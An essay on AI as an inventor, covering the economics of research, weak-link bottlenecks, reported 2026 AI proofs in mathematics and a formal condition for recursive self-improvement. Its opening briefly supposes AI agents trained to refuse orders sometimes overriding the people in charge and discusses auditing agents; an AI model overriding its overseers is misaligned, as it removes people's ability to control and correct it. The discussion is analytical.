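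The most important difference is that companies and states consist of people. Every order passes through someone who may refuse it, leak it or resign. Buterin points out that such individuals have prevented nuclear wars and allowed the Berlin Wall to open. In November 1989, border officers let the crowds through without an order to open the gates. A ministry or an army made up of AI agents would have nobody in that position unless its makers trained the agents to refuse some orders. Those agents would then sometimes override the people in charge of them, which is what many people already fear from AI.

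In some ways, though, agents are easier to supervise than people. METR can give an agent the same task six times and compare the results, which no employer can do with a job applicant, who would remember the first attempt. Supervisors can record every command an agent issues and go back to an earlier version if a new one behaves badly. A company of agents might therefore be easier to audit than the East India Company was, if enough people had time to read the records, but Crawford already had no time for anything else when he was working with three or four agents.

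Most agents today work inside ordinary companies, where human managers can cancel a project and human engineers can refuse to release something they think is unsafe. What we know about restraining companies is therefore still useful, but it will become less so as firms replace these employees with AI.

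## Hybrid corn and earlier technologies that changed how inventions are made

People who call AI an inventor often begin by saying how much it will speed up research. Earlier technologies also sped up research, and a famous example is the method of breeding hybrid corn.

The economist Zvi Griliches (1957) asked in *Hybrid Corn* why farmers in some American states had switched to hybrid seed much earlier and faster than farmers in others. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the adoption figures for each area, then compared when the curves began, how steeply they rose and where they levelled off.

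People already knew in Darwin's day that a cross between two unlike corn plants can yield more than either parent. To make use of this, breeders first fertilise plants with their own pollen for several generations, which produces uniform but weak lines. A cross between two such lines grows well, but its weak mother plant bears so little seed that the seed is expensive. D. F. Jones solved this by 1918 with the double cross. The breeder crosses line A with line B and line C with line D, then crosses the offspring of the two pairs. The seed farmers buy then comes from a vigorous mother plant, which bears plenty of it.

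Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. But a hybrid that suited Iowa might not suit Alabama, which has a longer growing season and different pests, so breeders had to find good parents for each area. Griliches (1960) therefore called hybrid corn "an invention of a new method of innovating" in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*.

Farmers in parts of Iowa were planting a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Griliches warned against blaming southern farmers, because hardly anyone had bred good hybrids for them before the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the Corn Belt, where they could sell the most seed, and most southern research stations had produced little of use. The double cross made better corn possible in most places, but breeders still had to decide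 where to use it, and every trial took a growing season.

### Methods of invention and general-purpose technologies

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), Cockburn, Henderson and Stern apply Griliches's idea to machine learning. They distinguish a general-purpose technology from a method of invention, which changes how researchers look for new things and may do so in only one field.

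The electric motor was a general-purpose technology but not a method of invention, because engineers designed new machines for it in much the same way as before. The Oncomouse, a laboratory mouse with altered genes that make it prone to cancer, was a method of invention. It changed how medical researchers work but is of no use in designing aeroplanes. In *Grilichesian Breakthroughs*, Darby and Zucker add recombinant DNA, which made biotechnology possible, and the scanning probe microscope, which did the same for nanotechnology. A method of invention can also be a new way to organise research, such as the university, which Cockburn and colleagues mention.

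The digital computer belongs to both groups, and Cockburn and colleagues thought that deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's AI, could too. In their view, it could make existing searches cheaper, as the start-up Atomwise was trying to do by predicting which molecules would make useful drugs. It could also open up questions that nobody had been able to study, as the microscope did. Their example is reading the genome in ways that are beyond human perception.

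For evidence, they collected AI papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 and found that work on machine learning had shifted strongly towards practical applications after 2009. This shows that people in many fields were starting to use machine learning, but not that they were discovering more with it. At the time, no drug found by methods like Atomwise's had reached the market.

Inventors of research methods often have trouble getting paid, because the valuable products come later and other people make them. Breeders of hybrid corn were lucky to avoid this problem because, as Darby and Zucker note, the seed did not propagate itself, so farmers who wanted the same yield had to buy new seed each year. Machine learning lacks this protection because many of its basic methods are public. Cockburn and colleagues expected companies to compete for large private collections of data instead, and feared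 that this would slow researchers without access to them.

### Invention by trying everything

Much invention takes more patience than insight. Thomas Edison's laboratory tested thousands of materials for the filament of the light bulb. Selman Waksman screened more than ten thousand microbial strains to find streptomycin and other antibiotics, and Carl Bosch's company tried tens of thousands of materials as catalysts for turning nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Crawford uses these examples to argue that AI can speed up research without being smarter than the researchers, if it makes it easier to read the literature, run simulations and test many possibilities, and perhaps one day to run experiments in robotic laboratories.

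Crawford's examples make AI look less unusual. Waksman's screening let ordinary laboratory workers find drugs that no chemist could have designed, and it needed no computers. If AI makes such searches a thousand times cheaper, that will matter a great deal, but it will continue a change that was well under way by the 1940s.

In each of these searches, though, people still had to decide what to look for and where before the trials began. Edison had decided that an electric lamp was worth having, and Waksman had guessed that soil microbes might make chemicals that kill other microbes. People also had to recognise a success and know what to do with it. Computers did not remove the need for this work. Chad Jones points out that they can invert matrices very quickly, but people have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

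A method of invention that also did this work would supply the inventor, which no earlier method has done. In April 2026, *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026) argued that AI was still a tool for people who exercise judgement, citing as evidence that it could not derive general relativity by itself. AI proved several famous mathematical conjectures later that year, so this view may already be out of date.

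### Why the supply of researchers matters

Economists treat the growth of ideas as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each one achieves. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that the number of researchers is rising fast while each one achieves less. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip. Keeping up the same pace of doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so the industry had to double its research staff every ten or eleven years.

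This weakens the case that more researchers will bring faster growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American research group EIG, considers what would happen if AI scientists flooded the economy with ideas, and points out that the world has already added a great many human scientists.

A simple version of the economists' equation is

new ideas per year = S × A^φ

where S is the number of researchers and A is the stock of ideas that people already have. The exponent φ describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is above zero, they help, as calculus helped physicists. If φ is below zero, they make the search harder on balance, because people have already found the easy ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a value of −2, which they take from Bloom and colleagues.

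Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, which is S / A³ when φ is −2. If the stock of ideas doubles, A³ becomes eight times as large, and it takes eight times as many researchers to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Countries have kept adding researchers by educating more people and moving more of them into research, but they can't do so forever. It takes about 25 years to raise and train a researcher, and although new ideas make countries richer, richer countries don't have more children who could become researchers.

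Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out what happens if AI replaces people in all the tasks of research. The number of researchers drops out of the equation, and K, the stock of machines, takes its place:

new ideas per year = K × A^φ

The equation looks almost the same, but companies can build machines much faster than parents can raise children. More ideas make the economy more productive, a more productive economy can produce more machines, and the machines find more ideas. Aghion and colleagues prove that if φ is above zero, this loop speeds up so much that income becomes infinite by a certain date. This is the same impossible result as Crawford's extrapolation from the three ages.

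The result depends on φ being above zero, and the evidence from Bloom and colleagues suggests that it is below. If φ is −2 and people still make all the goods, then in the same equations machines and ideas both keep increasing, but by a smaller percentage each year, because new ideas become harder to find faster than the economy can build machines to look for them. Growth does run away if machines make the goods as well, since they can then also make more machines. So whether growth would run away in an economy that could copy its inventors also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and whether people or machines make the goods.

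These equations leave out another advantage of copying. Crawford describes AI workers as a "tunable workforce" because a company can change a model, test it against a standard benchmark and keep the change if it helps. An employer can't do this with people, who differ too much and leave too often. If this worked for AI researchers, developers could improve inventors by trial and error, as Edison did with filaments.

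Aghion and colleagues also consider a case in which AI does only part of the research. Machines have long been taking over research tasks, from typing up results to sequencing genomes. Suppose 1,000 researchers share 100 tasks, ten to each task. If machines take over 90 of the tasks, 100 people can work on each remaining task, almost as if the number of researchers had grown tenfold. A single round of automation usually gives only a one-time gain. But if machines take over a fixed share of the remaining tasks every year, it is as if the research workforce kept growing. AI could therefore raise growth for a very long time without replacing all human researchers.

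### When nine steps out of ten take no time

The last few tasks that AI can't speed up can still limit the pace of a whole project. Suppose a company develops a new battery in ten steps, each of which takes a month and can't begin until the one before is finished. If AI makes nine of the steps instantaneous, the project still takes a month because of the remaining step, so speeding up those nine steps can make research at most ten times faster. If AI did the nine steps only ten times as fast as people, the project would take 1.9 months, which is already more than five times faster than before. Even an infinitely fast AI could not quite double that speed.

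A tenfold gain would still be extraordinary. According to Crawford, Dario Amodei predicts that powerful AI could make biology and medicine advance ten times as fast, achieving a century of progress in a decade. Projects could speed up that much even if AI couldn't shorten one step in ten, provided that all ten steps originally took equal time and the other nine became instantaneous. But steps rarely take equal time. If nine steps take a month each and the tenth is a three-year clinical trial, the project takes 45 months, and making the nine steps instantaneous shortens it to 36.

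The gain also depends on how the work is divided. If nine of the ten steps became instantaneous, a single team that carries each project through all ten could finish ten times as many projects. But a large laboratory might have a separate team for each step, with ten projects under way at once, and already finish one a month. Each project would get through that laboratory sooner, but the tenth team would still finish only one a month. The laboratory would discover more only if the other nine teams could help with the tenth step, and they may not be able to if, for example, it involves waiting for a patient's disease to progress.

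In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on what share of the research tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. If AI became a hundred times better at designing molecules, the number of drugs it produced would still depend largely on how much of the other research it could do and on the bottlenecks that remained.

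### Weak links

The ten-step example assumes that nothing can make up for a slow step. Jones and Tonetti allow one task to substitute slightly for another, but they still assume that every task is essential. Economists call such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist quotes Chad Jones's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, even though almost everything else worked.

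Jones and Tonetti ask how much output would rise if AI did some group of tasks in unlimited amounts and everything else stayed the same. The answer is

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of spending that goes to those tasks and σ measures how easily other tasks can replace one that is scarce. They set σ at 0.3. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 2 percent. Unlimited mental work, if it made up a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. Even if machines did 95 percent of everything without limit, output would be only about 3.6 times as large.

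To support this view, Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving their machines. Improving machines that do the same tasks soon adds little, because the tasks that haven't been automated limit total output. The estimate is shaky, however, because it depends on which tasks businesses automated in each period, and Jones and Tonetti got this information by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

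When they also automate research, growth becomes explosive only once machines have taken over the last weak links. In one set of simulations, based on the record of American business, they compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which people always keep 3 percent of the tasks. The two look the same for about 75 years. If that is right, economic statistics will provide very little evidence in the lifetime of most people now working about whether AI can replace the last human researcher.

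Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups disagree mainly because of weak links. Economists expect essential human tasks to persist for a long time, while AI optimists mostly expect AI to learn them.

### Clancy and Besiroglu on whether AI can do all of it

*The Great Inflection?*, published in *Asterisk* in 2023, is a debate about this between Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, who was then at MIT and Epoch AI. Clancy took the sceptical side, although he writes in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that some fairly mainstream economic models imply the view he was arguing against.

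Clancy accepts that AI can produce ideas as human minds do, which no earlier technology could. But he sees nothing new in machines taking over mental work. People had to meet to pass on what they knew until books let them do it at a distance, and "computer" was once a human job. He imagines invention as a long list of required tasks. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, 1 percent of the researchers are free to help with the rest. If discoveries also get harder, so that every task needs 1 percent more work each year, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at its old pace. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century. AI would break the pattern only if it took over tasks much faster than earlier machines did or took over all of them.

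Besiroglu agrees, and he thinks AI will do it. Each earlier machine automated a small part of the work, and engineers had to design it and reorganise everything around it. Developers can improve a general AI model at many tasks at once by training it with more computing power, which companies can buy much faster than they can find good engineers. As machines take over more tasks, the remaining ones become relatively expensive, so investors have more reason to automate them. He doubts that AI able to do almost everything would still leave some tasks to humans after a millionfold increase in computing power.

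Clancy answers that investors have always had this incentive. Wages rose throughout the twentieth century and companies spent far more on research, yet growth did not speed up. This answer is good on incentives but doesn't address Besiroglu's point about generality. Nobody in the twentieth century could buy a machine that learned many different jobs, so the record can't show what happens when such machines are available.

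They also disagree about how much partial automation would achieve. Besiroglu supposes that AI does three-quarters of all tasks, and estimates that ten times as many AI workers would then do at least as much good as doubling all human work. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, if those tasks account for three-quarters of spending and σ is 0.3, even an unlimited number of AI workers would raise output by only about 81 percent. If σ is 0.5, they could quadruple it. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores people who move to the remaining tasks. Still, much of the disagreement depends on the value of σ, which is hard to measure in the economy as a whole and probably harder in research.

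Clancy's broader objection is that "a billion little bottlenecks" will slow AI down. These include regulation and the need to learn on the job, both of which Narayanan and Kapoor later stressed. Engineers also have to build a rocket before they can learn from its failure, and some of the data that AI needs may not exist. Clancy says no single obstacle would be enough, but they add up.

Besiroglu replies that researchers could do many experiments at once. A company could launch tens or hundreds of different rocket designs at nearly the same time, instead of launching one, studying the explosion and trying again a year later. This would waste a lot of rockets, but a much richer society might be willing to pay for them. AI could also design more informative experiments and replace some experiments with simulations.

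This would work well for the inventions on Crawford's list. With enough workers and equipment, Edison could have tested all his filaments in a few weeks, because no test depended on the result of another. It works less well where one experiment determines what to try next, for instance when a rocket's second fault appears only after engineers have fixed the first. If a drug causes harm after five years, a trial with more patients will detect the harm more reliably but no sooner. Clancy rightly calls many of Besiroglu's replies speculative, but his own list also consists largely of guesses about what will be difficult for AI.

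Besiroglu has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He expects AI to replace human workers, but according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, he doesn't find it plausible that AI will suddenly improve itself in an intelligence explosion.

How soon AI could replace inventors probably depends on the field. Oettl points out that new drugs and chips need physical tests, whereas an AI that writes software can design, test and revise it thousands of times on a computer. Mathematicians need even less equipment, and a computer can check a finished proof if it is written in the right form. If AI can replace human inventors at all, it should be able to do so in mathematics before medicine.

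## Mathematics in 2026 as a test of AI as an inventor

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerned how many pairs among a given number of dots can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks. By December AI had settled several of the most famous problems in mathematics, and mathematicians were struggling just to follow the proofs.

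Old problems are a good test of whether AI can invent, because many clever people have already failed to solve them. A model that writes a useful program may only be recombining programs from its training data, but nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. Obscure problems call for more care, because their solutions may already have been published. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems, 14 of which were already in earlier papers.

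Computers can also check the proofs. Lean is a programming language in which someone writes out a statement and every step of its proof, and a small program called a kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. According to Novaknown, about 38 of 290 Lean files that OpenAI released in October did not state the same theorem as the accompanying paper. So people still have to read the statement, which is usually short, but they can trust the proof without reading it.

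### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 7 and 31, have no divisors except 1 and themselves. They become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million.

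Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026. He had chosen the problem long before AI could help. Alpöge writes that as a student he secretly planned to take it up decades later, and tried to learn every tool he thought he might need.

The approach grew out of a method that Sergei Stepanov devised around 1969 to show that certain equations have few solutions. Stepanov constructed a function that has a zero repeated many times at every solution, just as x² has a zero repeated twice at x = 0. A function of a given size can have only so many zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for many of them, there can't be many solutions. Counting repeated zeros requires calculus, and nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers. In October Alpöge recognised a weak form of Stepanov's method, without the repeated zeros, in a proof that OpenAI's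 model had produced. He then found a simplified setting in which two useful ideas worked together, and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for primes.

After that, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced" him. They imitated repeated zeros by chaining constructions called theta lifts, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be. For a sum over the numbers up to a million, the chain would have about a thousand links. Alpöge admits that he knows little about one of the fields the argument relies on. The work took less than six weeks, according to the dates in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

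The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and took a day to check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on November 21, after dozens of people had compiled the code. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Experts had already vetted the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that the code proved that version.

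Understanding the proof will take longer. Alpöge also had a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he thought it too unreadable to publish. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide that still relies on thirteen steps it does not prove. But Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument quickly, and by November 25 Michael Rubinstein was checking a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

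The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone (Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*). Alpöge's account supports him about the approach but not about the rest of the proof, because Alpöge could not have completed that part alone either, at least not in six weeks.

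### The Unique Games Conjecture

Suppose a school wants to divide its pupils between two classrooms in a way that separates as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Finding the best division takes far too long when there are many pupils, but a fast method always separates at least 87 percent as many pairs as the best division. The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than this unless a family of famously hard problems turns out to be easy. The conjecture has similar implications for many other problems of scheduling, grouping and matching.

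The conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two items, and the colour of one dictates the colour of the other. Khot conjectured that it is extremely hard to tell a puzzle in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from one in which hardly any can.

OpenAI released a proof on October 6, along with hundreds of other results. People had posed the problem and chosen to give it to the model, but they seem to have contributed little else. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) counts 372 results and reports that a single agent produced almost all of them, each from a single prompt. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

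The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the release on his blog the next day (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. Researchers in her field use codes that spread a small piece of information over a long string, so that a test can detect cheating by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz told him that the model had invented a completely new code, "some alien craziness" unlike the ones she and her colleagues used. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI, and she had to ask another OpenAI model to collect claims scattered throughout it. She still thinks there may be a more natural proof.

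This is better evidence that AI can find an approach by itself than the Riemann proof is, since no mathematician guided the AI as Alpöge did there. But it is weaker in another respect, because a company that tries many problems and publishes its successes may be finding the ones that suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, points out that this explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI (Mowshowitz quotes him).

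### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, and every point on the flat slice through its equator stays on that slice. Mathematicians call the axis and the slice invariant subspaces. They had wondered for decades whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. If a rule moves the points of such a space without bending straight lines or stretching anything beyond a fixed limit, must it keep some smaller flat slice within itself? (The slice has to include its own limit points, since otherwise the answer is easy.)

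On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a paper, with Claude as its author, that describes a rule with no such slice, so the answer is no. Human mathematicians had posed the problem. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an internal Claude model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The auditors rebuilt the Lean version, ran it through three kernels and confirmed that its formal statement was about the right kind of space.

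The last check mattered because mathematicians already had such examples in spaces with lengths but no angles. Per Enflo, who constructed the first one, posted a preprint in 2023 that gave the opposite answer for Hilbert spaces. The question was still open three years later, when a check in Lean settled it within days.

Anthropic's researchers were able to read and confirm this argument themselves, so an AI proof need not be a monster that nobody can read.

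### Answers that experts did not expect

Some of the year's other results contradicted what most experts believed, which makes it hard to argue that the models only repeat opinions from their training data. One concerns multiplying two square tables of numbers. For tables with n rows, the method taught at school takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and many researchers were sure that the exponent could fall to almost 2. In October OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the proof shocked him, because he had thought that ruling out an exponent of 2 would be nearly as hard as the most famous open problem in computer science.

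A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of another central conjecture. The conjecture is that computing the permanent of a table of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than computing the determinant, a similar-looking calculation (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The two proofs give different estimates of how many more. Human inventors have often made the same discovery at about the same time but rarely publish on the same day. The coincidence suggests that such proofs no longer depend on one exceptional person or one company's model.

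### Why Patel changed his mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had pressed Cowen about bottlenecks in 2024, was a moderate on how soon AI would surpass people, and early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He had argued for a year and a half that AI models are less useful at work because they lack basic abilities to learn, as he recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). In 2024 he had asked Dario Amodei why models with so much knowledge of so many fields don't connect ideas across them and make discoveries.

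AI models now solve open problems in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes how fast this happened. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids and is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The company had begun training the model on August 28, and by September 21 it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

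Others were just as surprised. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters had put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 at 10 percent. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Months of argument in the 2022 forecasting tournament hardly changed anyone's views, but watching AI solve these problems changed Patel's a great deal in three months.

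The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either, and that AI research needs these abilities even less. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a long list of proved conjectures less than a new idea like group theory. An AI company mostly wants a recipe that trains a better model, and will use it even if nobody knows why it works.

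He infers from this that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects automated research to bring so much progress in a single year that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, or even 2027.

Only the first half of this argument rests on mathematics. The proofs show that AI can make discoveries where ideas can be tested quickly and clearly, as they can in some AI research. They are not direct evidence that AI will become a great surgeon or engineer. Patel relies on self-improvement for that claim, so someone can find the proofs as impressive as he does and still reject his date.

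### Proofs are cheap to check

The opposing reading is that AI did so well in mathematics because proofs can be checked easily and reliably, while results in most other fields can't. During training, developers can let a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward it only for correct answers. Once the model is in use, a checker can discard its mistakes. If a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, Lean can identify it, and the problem is solved. If it found a safe and effective drug once in a thousand attempts, someone would have to pick that drug out from the other 999, and the final stage would require clinical trials. Machines also have to be built and run before anyone knows how long they last, and a new way of running schools may take a decade to judge, with people still arguing about the results.

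Marcus similarly argues that the Riemann proof relied on Lean and Mathlib, and that nothing like them exists for biology or business. Mathlib contains over two million lines of mathematics, which hundreds or even thousands of people wrote over several years. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an amazing achievement that did not generalise to much else.

The comparison with Deep Blue is poor because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and summarises contracts. The models did not always need Lean to find a proof, either. Aaronson notes that only some of the October results came with a Lean version, and OpenAI has been adding others as it obtains them. This weakens Marcus's argument but does not refute it, because OpenAI may still have used automatic checks in training.

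There is also some evidence from physics. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation in his old field that seemed to require too much computation to be practical. He chose the problem because he had attempted something similar and knew it was hard. Claude did it within a month (von Hippel, 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*). But the calculation had a definite answer, which makes it much more like a proof than a drug trial.

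Yudkowsky, who fears AI, and Marcus, who thinks people overrate it, largely agree that AI is best suited to problems whose answers can be tested. Yudkowsky says the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes building better AI. Marcus stresses how many problems can't be tested this way. The 2026 proofs can't settle their disagreement because they all solve problems whose answers can be tested.

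Even in mathematics, checking that a proof is correct is only part of the work. At a summit at OpenAI, the mathematician Daniel Litt told a story in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls (Litt 2026, *The End of Mathematics*). He did not offer it as a prediction, but it illustrates how the number of theorems can grow without people understanding more mathematics.

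### Deutsch's test

The physicist David Deutsch, whose book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) many progress writers admire, cares about understanding more than output. He thinks the ability to create explanations is what distinguishes people. An explanation accounts for what we see by describing what is really there and how it works, and a good one is hard to vary. The tilt of the Earth's axis no longer explains the seasons if you change the details. But the Greek myth that winter comes because Persephone has to return to the underworld would work just as well with any other god and any other grievance. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks they can come to understand anything that anyone can. In his view, a machine with this ability would be a person too, and he has long argued that making one requires a new philosophical idea, not just more computing power.

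Deutsch has also said what would change his mind. In a public conversation in September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to imagine that a future model had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile quantum physics with Einstein's theory of gravity. The model could also tell the story of how it did this, including what problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen them. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. He had once thought that no program could hold an open-ended conversation without being a true general intelligence, but he had already given up that view.

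In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who twenty years ago would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem, but who now say they will take notice only when it does something else. Deutsch named his standard in advance, so this complaint doesn't fairly apply to him as long as he keeps to it.

The 2026 results meet part of Deutsch's standard. The new code in the Unique Games proof and the chain of theta lifts look like creative ideas, and they startled experts who had spent years on these subjects. OpenAI also published ten summaries of its model's reasoning, and Claude compiled a timeline of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so the models can produce some account of what they did. Deutsch would not mind that nobody has read all 17 million lines. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he mocked people who distrusted a computer's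 proof of the four-colour theorem because it was too long to read, though they had never checked every neuron in their own heads.

The results still lack a reason for choosing the problem. Alpöge can explain why he wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and his explanation goes back to his childhood. OpenAI's model worked on the Unique Games Conjecture because someone prompted it to. Deutsch asked only for a reason to take up a problem, not for a new problem, and quantum gravity is itself an old one. The model's case is therefore not helped by the fact that Moshkovitz adopted a conjecture Khot had posed. The results are also mostly answers to questions that somebody had stated exactly, whereas a theory of quantum gravity would have to explain why the world is as it is. I expect Deutsch would say that the models have not passed, though they are much closer than when he agreed to the test.

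Deutsch's standard is stricter than the one AI would have to meet to replace inventors. A company that wants a faster algorithm will happily choose the problem itself and let AI do the rest, so AI could take over most of the work of discovery without ever becoming a person in Deutsch's sense.

### How researchers reacted

Some of the people whose problems AI solved had mixed feelings. Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years as a graduate student on a problem in quantum computing that OpenAI's model later solved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he wrote that this affected him more personally than the earlier announcements had. Moshkovitz could imagine a future that is "heavenly" for mathematicians with vision and creative ideas, because AI could check those ideas and carry them out. But people usually develop such vision by spending years on problems that AI can now solve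 in an afternoon. If young mathematicians no longer do so, there may be few people left to decide which problems are worth solving or to explain the answers to everyone else.

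## AI research done by AI and the claim of self-improvement

People used technologies to improve those same technologies long before AI. The accuracy of a lathe depends partly on the long screw that moves its cutting tool. Nineteenth-century machinists used their best lathes to cut better screws, built those screws into the next lathes, and repeated the process. Chips have a similar history. Engineers drew the circuits of early chips by hand, but a modern chip has billions of transistors, and nobody could arrange them without software that runs on earlier chips.

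Both loops depended on people. Someone had to notice that a screw was uneven and work out how to correct it. Chip design needed more people as computers got better, because improvements became harder to find.

With AI, the loop might run without people. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, described this possibility in 1965, in a passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

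"Unquestionably" is too strong. The second machine is a better researcher than the first, but its problem is harder because the first has already found the easier improvements. An explosion follows only if the machines' research ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving them further.

### The condition for an explosion

Let C be all the AI research done so far, and let A be the ability of AI to do research. Suppose that

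A = C^r

The exponent r is the number of times A doubles when C doubles once. If r is 1, doubling the research doubles AI's ability. If r is 2, doubling the research quadruples AI's ability. If r is ½, it takes four times as much research to double AI's ability.

Now suppose AI does all the research, so that the amount of new research each year is proportional to A. In suitable units,

new research per year = A = C^r

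Dividing by C gives the growth rate of research, C^(r − 1). If r is above 1, this rate rises without limit as research accumulates. If r is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, research and ability keep increasing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

In percentage terms, A grows r times as fast as C, so the growth rate of A is r × C^(r − 1), or r × A^(1 − 1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is about 11 percent less time if r = 1.2 and about 19 percent more if r = 0.8.

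These small differences add up. Ten doublings would make AI about a thousand times as able. If the first doubling takes six months, all ten take five years when r is 1, a little over three years when r is 1.2, and more than twelve years when r is 0.8. With r at 1.2, AI's ability would become infinite under the formula after about four and a half years, which is impossible, so something outside the formula would have to stop the process first.

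Past research implies very different values of r. The chip industry doubled its research staff every ten or eleven years while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two, which makes r roughly 5. For the whole economy, Jones and Tonetti's figure of −2 for φ makes r about ⅓, since each doubling of ideas takes three doublings of research.

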